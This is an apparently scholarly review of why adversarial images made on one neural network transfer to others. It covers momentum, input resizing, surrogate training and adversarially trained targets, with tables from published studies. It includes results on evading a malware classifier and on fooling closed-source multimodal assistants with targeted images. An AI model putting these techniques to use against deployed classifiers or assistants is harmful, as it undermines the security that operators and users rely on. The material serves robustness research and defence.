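Ten steps is few for a white-box attack. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), white-box attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 8 generally converge in under 1,000 steps of size 1, and need more steps as the budget grows or the step size shrinks. For every target in *LGV* (2022), I-FGSM images made on an ordinary network transferred best at around 50 steps. If transfer can keep improving up to 50 steps, overfitting is a poor explanation for low transfer at ten.

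Some attacks do get worse with more steps, however. *LGV* also used a surrogate built from many sets of weights, collected by training the original network further. The transfer rate of images made on this surrogate was already falling by 50 steps on two Inception networks, though not on targets from the ResNet family, to which the surrogate belonged. This is what one would expect if later steps fit something that related networks share and more distant ones lack.

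*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) has the clearest case at a fixed step size. It reports targeted attacks on ensembles of surrogates with a budget of 20, scored by top-5 success on ResNet-152 and VGG-16. With a step size of 5, attacks with many iterations transferred worse than attacks with few. Shrinking steps cannot explain this, because the step size did not change. With large steps, more iterations improved transfer, and the best step size was about 15. The paper suggests that small steps let the attack settle into an overfitted solution, while large ones keep it moving. Large steps also keep most pixel values near the edge of the budget, so the advantage of a step size of 15 may again be partly due to a larger perturbation.

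The effect of adding steps also depends on the target model. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) compared 50 steps with 10 at several step sizes, using two momentum-based attacks on Inception v3. Using 50 steps raised success on undefended models by an average of 6.9%. On defended models, one of the two attacks first improved with more steps and then declined. Large steps did better on undefended models and small steps on defended ones. The paper suggests that a defended model's loss resembles the surrogate's less closely, so an attack needs small steps to reach a suitable high point.

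For untargeted attacks on ordinary networks, the small perturbation seems to explain better than overfitting why ten-step I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM. The evidence for overfitting is stronger when the target differs more from the surrogate, or when the attacker wants the target to output a particular label.

*SoK* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, recommends running attacks until success levels off, but also finds that success sometimes falls with more steps. An attacker who cannot see the target's answers cannot know beforehand how many steps will work best.

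### Why targeted attacks take hundreds of steps

A targeted attack has to make one chosen class score above all the others on a network whose gradients the attacker does not have, and ten steps are rarely enough. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an experiment in which one competing team made targeted images in ten steps, using a single network for each. The images generally worked on the network used to make them, but their success rates on other networks were close to zero.

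The rank of the chosen class shows how far a targeted attack is from succeeding. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, plain I-FGSM with 200 steps of size 4 made ResNet-50 predict the chosen label for 92.4% of images, but DenseNet-121 did so for only 0.5%. The chosen class had a mean rank of 321 on DenseNet-121, so on average about 320 other classes still scored higher. Combining three I-FGSM variants improved the mean rank to 22 and raised the success rate to 38.2%.

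The number of steps matters much more for these improved attacks than for plain I-FGSM. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports how often targeted attacks made on ResNet-50 succeed against Inception v3 after different numbers of steps. All the attacks use the logit loss, which raises only the chosen class's score. Zhao, Liu and Larson had adopted this loss in *On Success and Simplicity* (2021). Admix is a later variant of I-FGSM, and RAP is the addition the 2022 paper proposes.

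| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Admix | 1.4% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Admix with RAP | 0.6% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 16.5% | 17.1% |

RAP seems to make the attack worse at ten steps, but at 100 it more than doubles the success rate, so a comparison at ten steps would have picked the wrong attack. Plain I-FGSM does no better with 400 steps than with 100, so extra steps help here only if the attack already moves in a direction that other networks share.

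Attacks on current commercial systems show a similar plateau. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted images on six such models that accept pictures and text, with 100 image pairs per model. The mean success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, fell to 82.5% at 400 and recovered to 84.5% at 500. All six models showed the drop at 400, so it may be more than chance, but the recovery at 500 does not fit a steady decline from overfitting.

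### A comparison on malware

The overfitting explanation has also spread beyond images. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared FGSM with PGD in attacks on a classifier that labels software files as harmless or malicious. The classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among 200 decision trees and has no gradient to follow, so they trained a small neural network on its labels as the surrogate. They represented each file as 30 numbers, such as file size and number of sections, rescaled to a common spread. They altered these numbers directly and did not turn the results back into working programs.

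FGSM fooled the forest more often than PGD at all eight budgets. The forest's error rate averaged 36.6% under FGSM and 30.7% under PGD. Alevcan and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting by PGD.

PGD took ten steps of a quarter of the budget each, so it could make up for contrary steps more easily than an attack with α = ε/T. Its perturbations were still smaller than FGSM's at every budget, with an L2 norm 21.4% lower on average. This difference in size is a plausible cause, because each decision in a tree compares one number with a threshold, and a larger change crosses more thresholds. The published comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of overfitting.

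The published figures allow a rough correction for the difference in perturbation size. At a budget of 0.10, PGD's L2 norm is 0.782 times FGSM's. Because FGSM's norm is proportional to its budget, FGSM would produce a perturbation of the same size at a budget of about 0.078. Interpolating between the two nearest FGSM results estimates how FGSM would have done at that budget.

| Budget | PGD | FGSM, same budget | FGSM, same size as PGD (estimate) |
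|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 19.7% | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| 0.03 | 24.4% | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| 0.05 | 27.8% | 32.1% | 30.3% |
| 0.075 | 32.5% | 38.9% | 34.6% |
| 0.10 | 36.2% | 45.4% | 39.7% |
| 0.15 | 43.7% | 52.9% | 47.8% |
| 0.20 | 45.2% | 52.7% | 52.9% |

Across these seven budgets, FGSM's average lead shrinks from 6.3 points to 3.3. The smallest budget, 0.01, is excluded because there is no smaller FGSM result to interpolate from. On this estimate, perturbation size accounts for about half of the difference, and something else, possibly overfitting, accounts for the rest. The split is very uncertain because it comes from one pair of models and 1,195 test files.

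The surrogate results raise a more serious doubt. Alevcan and colleagues report a transferability score, which is the error rate on the target divided by the error rate on the surrogate. Dividing the target's error rate by this score gives a surrogate error rate of about 66% for both attacks at all eight budgets. That conflicts with their statement that success on the surrogate rises with the budget, and they may have used one fixed surrogate rate throughout. If the figures are right, PGD fooled the surrogate no more often than FGSM did, so there is little sign that it fit the surrogate more closely, as the overfitting argument requires.

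## When two models share the directions that raise their loss

In the 2026 benchmark, the same I-FGSM images fooled the convolutional network VGG-16 36.5% of the time and the vision transformer ViT 7.5% of the time. Because the perturbations were identical, the gap must come from the targets. Differences in clean error may explain part of it, and the rest must come from how each target's loss responds to the perturbations. An explanation of transfer therefore has to involve the target as well as the surrogate.

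### The effect of the surrogate's step on the target

Write gᵢ for the surrogate's gradient at pixel value i, and hᵢ for the target's gradient at the same place. FGSM changes each pixel value by ε · sign(gᵢ). Putting that change into the linear approximation of the target's loss gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × [sign(g₁)h₁ + sign(g₂)h₂ + … + sign(gₙ)hₙ]

On the surrogate, the same step produces

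rise in the surrogate's loss ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

The second sum does not depend on the target, so it can be large whether or not the image transfers. In the first sum, each pixel value adds |hᵢ| if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracts |hᵢ| if they have opposite signs. The sum is largest when all the signs match, as they would if the attacker had the target's weights.

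If an image has four pixel values and the target model's loss gradient is (3, −1, 0.5, −0.5), a white-box attacker could raise the target's loss by 5ε. The table shows how much an attacker could raise it using each of two surrogate models instead.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's gradient | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | |
| Signs of surrogate A | + | − | − | + | |
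| Effect on the target's loss, divided by ε | 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Signs of surrogate B | − | − | + | − | |
| Effect on the target's loss, divided by ε | −3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Surrogate A matches the target on only two of the four gradient signs, yet its step raises the target's loss by 3 out of a possible 5. Surrogate B matches on three, but its step lowers the target's loss because the one mismatch is at the pixel value where the target has its largest absolute gradient. The number of matching signs is therefore a poor guide to transfer. If w is the share of the target's total absolute gradient that lies where the signs match, the step achieves 2w − 1 of the white-box gain. This is 0.6 for A, where w is 4/5, and −0.2 for B, where w is 2/5.

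On a real photograph, a transferred step can change the target's loss much more than random noise does, even when w is barely above one half. Suppose the target's gradient has the same size at all 150,528 pixel values and the signs match at 52.5% of them. The transferred step then achieves 5% of the white-box gain. Random changes of ±ε would typically achieve 1/388, or about 0.26%, so the transferred step changes the target's loss about 19 times as much as noise of the same strength.

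Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work out the same argument mainly for a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The best step is then proportional to the gradient, and the fraction of the white-box gain that carries over is exactly the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

cosine = (g₁h₁ + … + gₙhₙ) / (√(g₁² + … + gₙ²) × √(h₁² + … + hₙ²))

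The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many papers use it to measure gradient alignment, even when the attack uses only the gradient's signs. The cosine can differ a good deal from the share of the white-box gain that a sign step achieves. If surrogate A's gradient were (0.1, −2, −2, 2), its cosine with the target's gradient would be only 0.03, but the sign step would achieve 60% of the white-box gain.

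Gu and colleagues describe a related ratio, from Liang and colleagues (2021), that avoids the linear approximation. It compares how far the target's output moves under the surrogate's perturbation with how far it moves under a perturbation made on the target itself. Computing it requires access to both models, so it is useful to researchers but not to a transfer attacker.

I-FGSM repeats the calculation at every step, with α in place of ε and both gradients taken at the current image xₜ. Small steps along the surrogate's gradient reliably raise the surrogate's loss, but they raise the target's loss only while the two gradients stay aligned. Gradients that are aligned at the clean image may be less aligned after several steps. Overfitting, as Dong and colleagues use the term, would appear here as a decline in alignment during the attack.

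### Where the linear approximation fails

Even perfect alignment does not guarantee transfer if the target's loss is curved. In the earlier example with a single pixel value, a step of 8 would add 5.6 to the loss if the slope at the clean image stayed constant, but the step overshoots the peak and lowers the loss. An attacker using a surrogate whose slope has the same sign at the clean image would take this same step.

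The linear term grows in proportion to the budget, but the main correction for curvature grows with the budget's square, so doubling the budget from 8 to 16 doubles the linear term and quadruples the correction. Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can hold for larger perturbations if the classifier is linear or has little curvature. This is more plausible for a strongly regularized model than for an ordinary ImageNet network at a budget of 16.

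A rise in the loss also does not always change the label. A target model that gives the true class a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. Its label is certain to stay correct until that probability falls to one half, where the loss is 0.69. A rise of 0.5 would therefore leave this label correct, but it could change the label of a photograph that started with a higher loss.

Some targets, such as random forests, have no useful gradient. A random forest's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds in its trees, so the linear sum would be zero. Demontis and colleagues still found that digits perturbed using other models often fooled random forests. In one tree, a node tested whether a pixel's value exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that value from 0 to 0.028, which sent the digit down the wrong branch.

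### Gradient size, alignment and stability

Demontis and colleagues derived three quantities from this account. The size of the target's input gradients limits how much any attack can raise its loss. Gradient alignment determines how much of that possible increase an attacker can achieve with a given surrogate. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss surface, which is how much its loss at a given image changes when the attacker retrains it on different data from the same source. If the loss changes a lot, the attack is probably moving toward local maxima that other models lack.

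To test these ideas, they trained models to distinguish handwritten 8s from 9s. They used two kinds of support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes), logistic regression, ridge regression and a small neural network. Each had a more complex and a less complex version. Complexity means how freely a model can fit its training data, and it is reduced by regularization, a penalty on large weights. In each of ten runs, the target and the surrogate learned from separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attack altered 1,000 test digits. The main comparison allowed a Euclidean change of 1, or about 9 per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale if spread evenly. A second study used Android apps, to which the attacker could add up to 30 features.

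The less complex version of each kind of model had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. All five comparisons on the digits had p-values below 0.01. With ten runs, a p-value that low is possible only if the same version did worse every time. The pattern does not hold across different kinds of model. The more complex logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

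They measured alignment as the cosine between the gradients of each surrogate and target, which requires no attack. In the most direct check of the linear account, this cosine correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error under transferred attacks to its error under white-box attacks. The cosine was also higher for pairs on which the attack produced similar perturbations.

Attacks made on less variable surrogates transferred better. On the digits, the less complex surrogate produced more errors in other models in all ten runs for all five kinds of model. On the apps, the same was true for three kinds. The p-values of 0.02 for the other two, logistic regression and the neural network, correspond to nine runs out of ten. Reducing the surrogate's training set to a fifth, or 1,180 digits, made surprisingly little difference.

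These results support the direction of each effect, but they come from small models on two-class problems. The attacks also limited the Euclidean size of the perturbation or the number of features changed, whereas I-FGSM limits the change to each pixel value. The results don't establish whether regularizing a surrogate keeps helping on large networks, and later results show that a surrogate can be regularized too much.

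### Fragile features that models share

The linear account shows what follows if two networks have aligned gradients, but it doesn't explain why separately trained networks would have them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that the networks learn the same patterns from the data.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any number computed from an image, and calls it useful if it correlates with the true label. A useful feature is "non-robust" if some permitted small change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Such a feature may mean nothing to a person and still help a network classify new photographs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use non-robust features as readily as ears or tails. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn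 many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will affect both networks.

Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features. They took a training image, chose another class and added a small perturbation that led an ordinary network to predict that class. They then relabelled the image with that class. A dog with an invisible "cat" perturbation, for example, went into the new training set as a cat. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered ones. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, which has small colour photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

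| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog is labeled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will classify real dogs as cats. Relying on visible features therefore lowers the network's accuracy on the test images, yet it still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. The random version is weaker evidence because Ilyas and colleagues report Goh's finding that a small part of the accuracy of a network trained on it can come from robust features that leak into the perturbations.

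To connect this with transfer, they trained five architectures on images altered with a ResNet-50 and relabelled by the fixed rule. ResNet-50's adversarial images most often fooled ordinarily trained versions of the architectures that had learned most from the relabelled images. We would expect this if the models shared features, but with only five architectures, some other similarity to ResNet-50 could produce the same pattern.

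The main objection comes from Nakkiran (2019), who constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer and found that a new network could not learn to classify from them. Some adversarial images are therefore "bugs" of one network and do not exploit useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial images can have other causes. Nakkiran's result limits their explanation of adversarial images in general, but it fits their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations without useful features were the ones that did not transfer.

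I-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient whether it reflects a feature that many models share or a quirk of the surrogate's weights, so the resulting image may contain both kinds of direction. Either can fool the surrogate, but only the shared features should help much against another model.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Networks of different design may learn different features even from the same photographs. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with targeted attacks, which are stricter because both networks must respond to the change in the same way. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and randomly chose another class as the target for each. They made the adversarial images on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16 and 300 steps, combining three I-FGSM variants with the logit loss.

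The success rate ranged from 15.3% to 77.9% across eight convolutional targets, but was 3.9% on ViT and 0.4% on CLIP. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and it classifies a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best. The version tested was a transformer, like ViT, but its training data and objective also differed from ResNet-50's, so architecture alone may not explain its result.

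A shared architecture family did not ensure a high transfer rate either. Among the convolutional targets, the rate was lowest on ResNet-50 v2, a revised version of the surrogate's architecture, and highest on DenseNet-121.

There is less evidence on transfer from transformers to convolutional networks. Shao and colleagues, cited by Springer and colleagues, found that transformers resist transferred images better than convolutional networks do, especially when the surrogate is convolutional. That suggests the difference in resistance is smaller when the surrogate is a transformer. Images made on ViT have also tended to transfer poorly to other models, which some researchers attribute to attacks that fail to exploit the architecture. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that the poor transfer may be partly due to how ViT is usually trained.

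### How much and how the surrogate trains

Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, found that a partly trained network can be a far better surrogate than a fully trained one, even though it is less accurate. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights after every epoch, or pass through the training images. They counted a network as fully trained when its loss on held-out images was lowest, which happened between epochs 80 and 89. When they attacked one ResNet-18 with images made on another, the surrogate worked best between about epochs 20 and 40, almost regardless of how long the target had trained.

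They used plain I-FGSM among other attacks, with 20 steps of about 1.3 and a budget of about 13. The table gives the share of images that each fully trained target still classified correctly, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Target | Fully trained ResNet-18 surrogate | Undertrained ResNet-18 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.40% | 2.20% |
| SENet-18 | 24.43% | 2.79% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 22.36% | 2.79% |
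| GoogLeNet | 35.42% | 5.61% |
| DenseNet-121 | 21.60% | 2.13% |

The two columns use the same attack and targets and differ only in the surrogate's weights, but failures fell by a factor of six to ten. Momentum helped on the fully trained surrogate but made almost no difference on the undertrained one, where 2.23% of images survived on ResNet-18 with it and 2.20% without it. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the improvement to a less curved loss surface, with fewer local peaks where the attack can get stuck, and to gradients that more models share.

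The gains were smaller and less consistent on ImageNet, where they report results for I-FGSM with momentum. Undertraining a ResNet-18 surrogate lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy after the attack from 24.14% to 18.33%. Undertraining a MobileNet-v2 surrogate helped slightly on two of the five targets and hurt slightly on the other three. They also compared the best intermediate epoch with one fixed reference, which favours undertraining a little. That cannot account for a 20-point gap on CIFAR-10, but it could matter for differences of a point or less. The best epoch was nearly the same for all targets, so an attacker could choose it by testing on other models.

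Techniques that make a classifier more accurate can also make it a worse surrogate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained surrogates with several kinds of data augmentation, which alters the training images or labels to help a network generalize. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. They used PGD on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16. Adversarial images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 61.7% of the time. The rate fell to 29.3% with the strongest Mixup setting and 19.3% with the strongest CutMix setting. Augmentation made the surrogate's gradients less similar to the target's, and stronger augmentation generally had a larger effect.

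This affects comparisons between published transfer rates. If the 2026 benchmark's surrogate used the weights the benchmark recommends, which were trained with heavier augmentation, its I-FGSM rates may be lower for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training can improve a surrogate if it alters the training images only very slightly. Springer and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks trained on images with changes up to a chosen Euclidean length, measured on pixel values from 0 to 1. A length of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, changes each pixel value by about 0.07 on the scale from 0 to 255. The table gives targeted success rates for the same photographs, attack and budget as before.

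| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Trained with length 0.1 | Trained with length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The slightly robust surrogate was better on every target, including the transformers. At a length of 1, the rates fell on the convolutional networks but rose further on ViT and CLIP. The best amount of adversarial training also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy instead of the logit loss, a length of 1 beat 0.1 on six of the eight convolutional targets.

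Springer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the features each network uses. They argue that a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, whereas a highly robust one does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks depend on. They also found that perturbations designed to imitate another image's internal features transferred poorly between ordinary networks. This finding qualifies the idea that any two networks learn similar fragile features, since they may share enough for some adversarial images to transfer without sharing most of the features they use.

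Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the same rise and fall in terms of gradients. Adversarial training makes a surrogate's loss surface smoother, so that the gradient changes less from one point to the next, but it also makes the gradient less similar to that of an ordinary target. In their measurements, a little adversarial training produced most of the smoothing and reduced similarity only slightly. Further training added little smoothness while similarity kept falling.

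They support this with a mathematical lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound depends on four properties on the surrogate's side: the white-box success rate, clean error, smoothness and gradient similarity. It has to include white-box success because they count an image as a transfer only if it fools both models.

The next table compares the untargeted success rates of PGD with ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates. Each cell gives the rate for the ordinary surrogate first.

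| Target and image collection | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNette | 11.2% / 14.7% | 28.7% / 52.1% | 61.7% / 96.5% |
| MobileNet-v2, ImageNette | 7.6% / 15.3% | 18.3% / 59.3% | 49.3% / 97.5% |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 70.7% / 65.3% | 93.0% / 92.2% | 98.6% / 98.6% |

On ImageNette, the advantage of adversarial training grew with the budget. On DenseNet-121, the adversarially trained surrogate started at a disadvantage, which disappeared as both surrogates' transfer rates approached 100%. A possible reason, under the linear account, is that a small budget keeps the image close to the original, where alignment matters most. With a larger budget, the attack has to follow the gradient farther, and a smooth surrogate gives more reliable directions over that distance.

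These results partly contradict Demontis and colleagues' advice to prefer strongly regularized surrogates. Smoothness helps only while the surrogate's gradients still resemble the target's. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore combined a training method that limits how strongly the outputs respond to changes in pixels with one that favors weights that can change slightly without raising the training loss much. On VGG-16 with a budget of 8, this combination reached a transfer rate of 76.6%, compared with 52.1% for adversarial training and 28.7% for the ordinary surrogate.

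### Adversarially trained targets

Strong adversarial training of the target reduces transfer far more than a change of architecture does. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested this in *RobustBlack* on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4. They counted an attack as successful if the target labelled the attacked image differently from the clean one, so an attack that altered nothing would score zero.

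With an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as surrogate, LGV fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.11% of images and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 2.92%. The table compares transfer attacks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that mostly use the target's own gradients. Every target in the table was adversarially trained, and Swin-L is a large transformer.

| Target | AutoAttack | I-FGSM with momentum | LGV |
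|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 1.28% | 2.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 1.68% | 2.92% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 1.34% | 2.58% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 0.56% | 1.03% |

Smaller gradients would make a target harder for every attacker to fool, but they cannot be the whole explanation here, because AutoAttack still changed ResNet-50's label on 43.84% of images. The transfer attacks succeeded on only a small fraction of that number, which suggests that ordinary and adversarially trained networks are poorly aligned. This also fits the 2026 benchmark, where most of the adversarially trained model's errors on I-FGSM images were probably errors it also made on the clean images.

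More steps narrow the gap only slightly. In another test by Djilani and colleagues, which apparently used a larger budget, five times as many steps raised the success rate of I-FGSM with momentum on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 10.52% to only 12.67%.

Changing the surrogate works better against robust targets. Replacing an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture raised the average success rate against these targets by between 6 and 7 percentage points. Ghost Networks, an attack that varies the surrogate's internal connections, went from 0.53% to 8.16% on Swin-L. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same replacement lowered the average by about 35 points, and Ghost Networks fell from 49.36% to 17.95%. Springer and colleagues had already found that targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded more often when the surrogate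 was more robust. Whether a strongly robust surrogate is a good choice therefore depends on whether the target is robust, which a transfer attacker may not know.

One defence in the *RobustBlack* tests combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. It ranked second of nine against AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much simpler adversarially trained networks that ranked lower. Djilani and colleagues suspect the ordinary network is the cause, because it resembles the surrogates that attackers usually choose. A target's resistance to white-box attacks can therefore be misleading about transfer, just as an attack's white-box success can be.

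The target's ordinary training settings also affect how well attacks transfer to it. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step, along with batch size, momentum and weight decay. They report that lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64% in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They argue that a lower rate produces a less smooth target whose gradients differ more from those of a typical surrogate.

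This seems to conflict with the finding by Demontis and colleagues that simpler, smoother targets are harder to fool. Both results are consistent with the linear account. A rougher target may have larger gradients, which help the attacker, but also less aligned ones, which hinder a transfer attack. Which effect is stronger depends on the models. Zimmer and Karame's upper bound on transfer does not show which is stronger, because greater roughness alone raises the bound. Their argument therefore depends on gradient similarity falling enough to compensate.

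Query attacks use the target model's own answers, so they do not need a surrogate with similar gradients. Zimmer and Karame found that higher learning rates improved robustness to these attacks by up to 28%, the opposite of their effect on transfer attacks. An owner who lowers the learning rate to defend against transferred images may therefore make the model easier to fool with queries.

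## Changes to the method that raise transfer

At each step, I-FGSM moves each pixel value according to the sign of one gradient, computed at one point on one surrogate. Researchers have changed each of these choices. Momentum adds gradients from earlier steps. Other changes compute the gradient on a resized copy of the image, at many points near it, or on several surrogates at once. The clipping and the budget stay the same, so each change also tests an explanation of why the original method transfers badly.

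### Momentum

Dong and colleagues replaced the current gradient with a running sum g, which starts at zero:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) }

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dong and colleagues divide by this sum to give every gradient the same total size, because they noticed that the scale varies from step to step. One reason it varies is the cross-entropy loss, which changes with the true class's score at a rate of 0.01 when the surrogate gives that class a probability of 0.99, and at a rate of 0.99 when the probability is 0.01. Without the division, gradients from late in the attack could outweigh the early ones.

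The decay factor μ sets how fast old gradients lose their influence. With μ = 0 the method is plain I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 all the normalised gradients count equally. In tests on Inception v3 with μ from 0 to 2, transfer was best when μ was about 1.

The table follows one pixel value through ten steps of 1.6 with μ = 1. The gradients are invented, in arbitrary units, and are the same for both attacks. (In a real attack they could differ from step 4 on, because the two images part during step 3.)

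| Step | Gradient | I-FGSM: change so far | Running sum | Momentum: change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | 1.6 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 2 | +2 | 3.2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.6 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | +2 | 3.2 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 5 | −2 | 1.6 | 4 | 8.0 |
| 6 | +1 | 3.2 | 5 | 9.6 |
| 7 | +2 | 4.8 | 7 | 11.2 |
| 8 | −1 | 3.2 | 6 | 12.8 |
| 9 | +1 | 4.8 | 7 | 14.4 |
| 10 | +1 | 6.4 | 8 | 16.0 |

I-FGSM reverses direction six times and ends at 6.4. The running sum never turns negative, so with momentum the value goes straight to the edge of the budget. With μ = 0.5, the value would step down once, at step 5, and end at 12.8.

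Momentum also reacts late when the gradient changes permanently. If a gradient of +3 is followed by a steady −1, the sum stays positive for two more steps, reaches zero at the fourth, and reverses the direction of the pixel's change at the fifth. This delay did not hurt the attack on the surrogate, where Dong and colleagues still measured success rates of 98.5% or more.

In 2017, Dong and colleagues found that adding momentum to I-FGSM raised its average success rate on other networks from 24.2% to 52.4%, compared with 28.6% for FGSM. These averages cover the twelve pairs of different, ordinarily trained networks in their main comparison. Against three adversarially trained networks, the averages were 10.6% for FGSM, 7.0% for I-FGSM and 17.0% with momentum. The iterative attacks used ten steps, and the perturbation budget was 16. Dong and colleagues combined momentum with several surrogates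 to win both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at that year's NIPS conference.

Momentum costs almost nothing. The attacker still computes one gradient per step and has to store one extra array.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues left the use of the gradient alone and changed the image on which the attacker computes it. At each step, with probability p, the attacker enlarges the current 299 by 299 image to a random size of up to 329 pixels a side, then places it at random in a 330 by 330 frame of zeros. Otherwise the image stays as it is. Writing D for this random operation, the update is

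xₜ₊₁ = Clip{ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(D(xₜ; p), y)) }

The attacker backpropagates through the resizing, so the gradient still has one entry for each pixel value of the original image. The attacker does not resize or pad the finished adversarial image. Each step uses one random draw and one gradient, so this change also adds little computation.

The idea of randomly resizing and padding the image comes from data augmentation. These random changes should keep the perturbation from depending on exact pixel positions in the surrogate. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding gave the best transfer.

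Their main tests used p = 0.5. The table averages their results for single surrogates over twelve pairs of different networks in each column.

| Attack | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.9% | 7.4% |
| I-FGSM | 15.6% | 3.3% |
| I-FGSM with resizing | 36.9% | 6.6% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 41.4% | 10.7% |
| I-FGSM with both | 65.3% | 18.5% |

On ordinary targets, resizing raises I-FGSM's transfer rate by 21 points and momentum raises it by 26. Together they add 50, slightly more than the sum. If both changes fixed the same fault, their combined gain should be smaller than the sum, so the result suggests that I-FGSM has at least two faults. On adversarially trained targets, I-FGSM with resizing alone has a lower transfer rate than FGSM, which is consistent with the poor gradient alignment between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

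### A better direction or a larger perturbation

In the pixel example, momentum raised the final change from 6.4 to 16. Momentum might therefore improve transfer because it produces a larger perturbation within the same budget, as Dong and colleagues noted.

*Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports that, with a budget of 16, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value was around 7 for PGD and around 12 for PGD with momentum. FGSM reaches nearly 16.

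They then compared seven ways of combining successive gradients, on four surrogates and nine targets. When they stopped every attack at the same loss on the surrogate, momentum transferred slightly worse than plain gradient steps and produced smaller perturbations. When they kept that stopping rule but added a reward for distance from the original image, every attack transferred better. When they instead stopped every attack at a root-mean-square change of 15, almost all transferred about equally well.

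*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that transfer rose when the overall size of the perturbation grew while the largest change to any pixel value stayed fixed.

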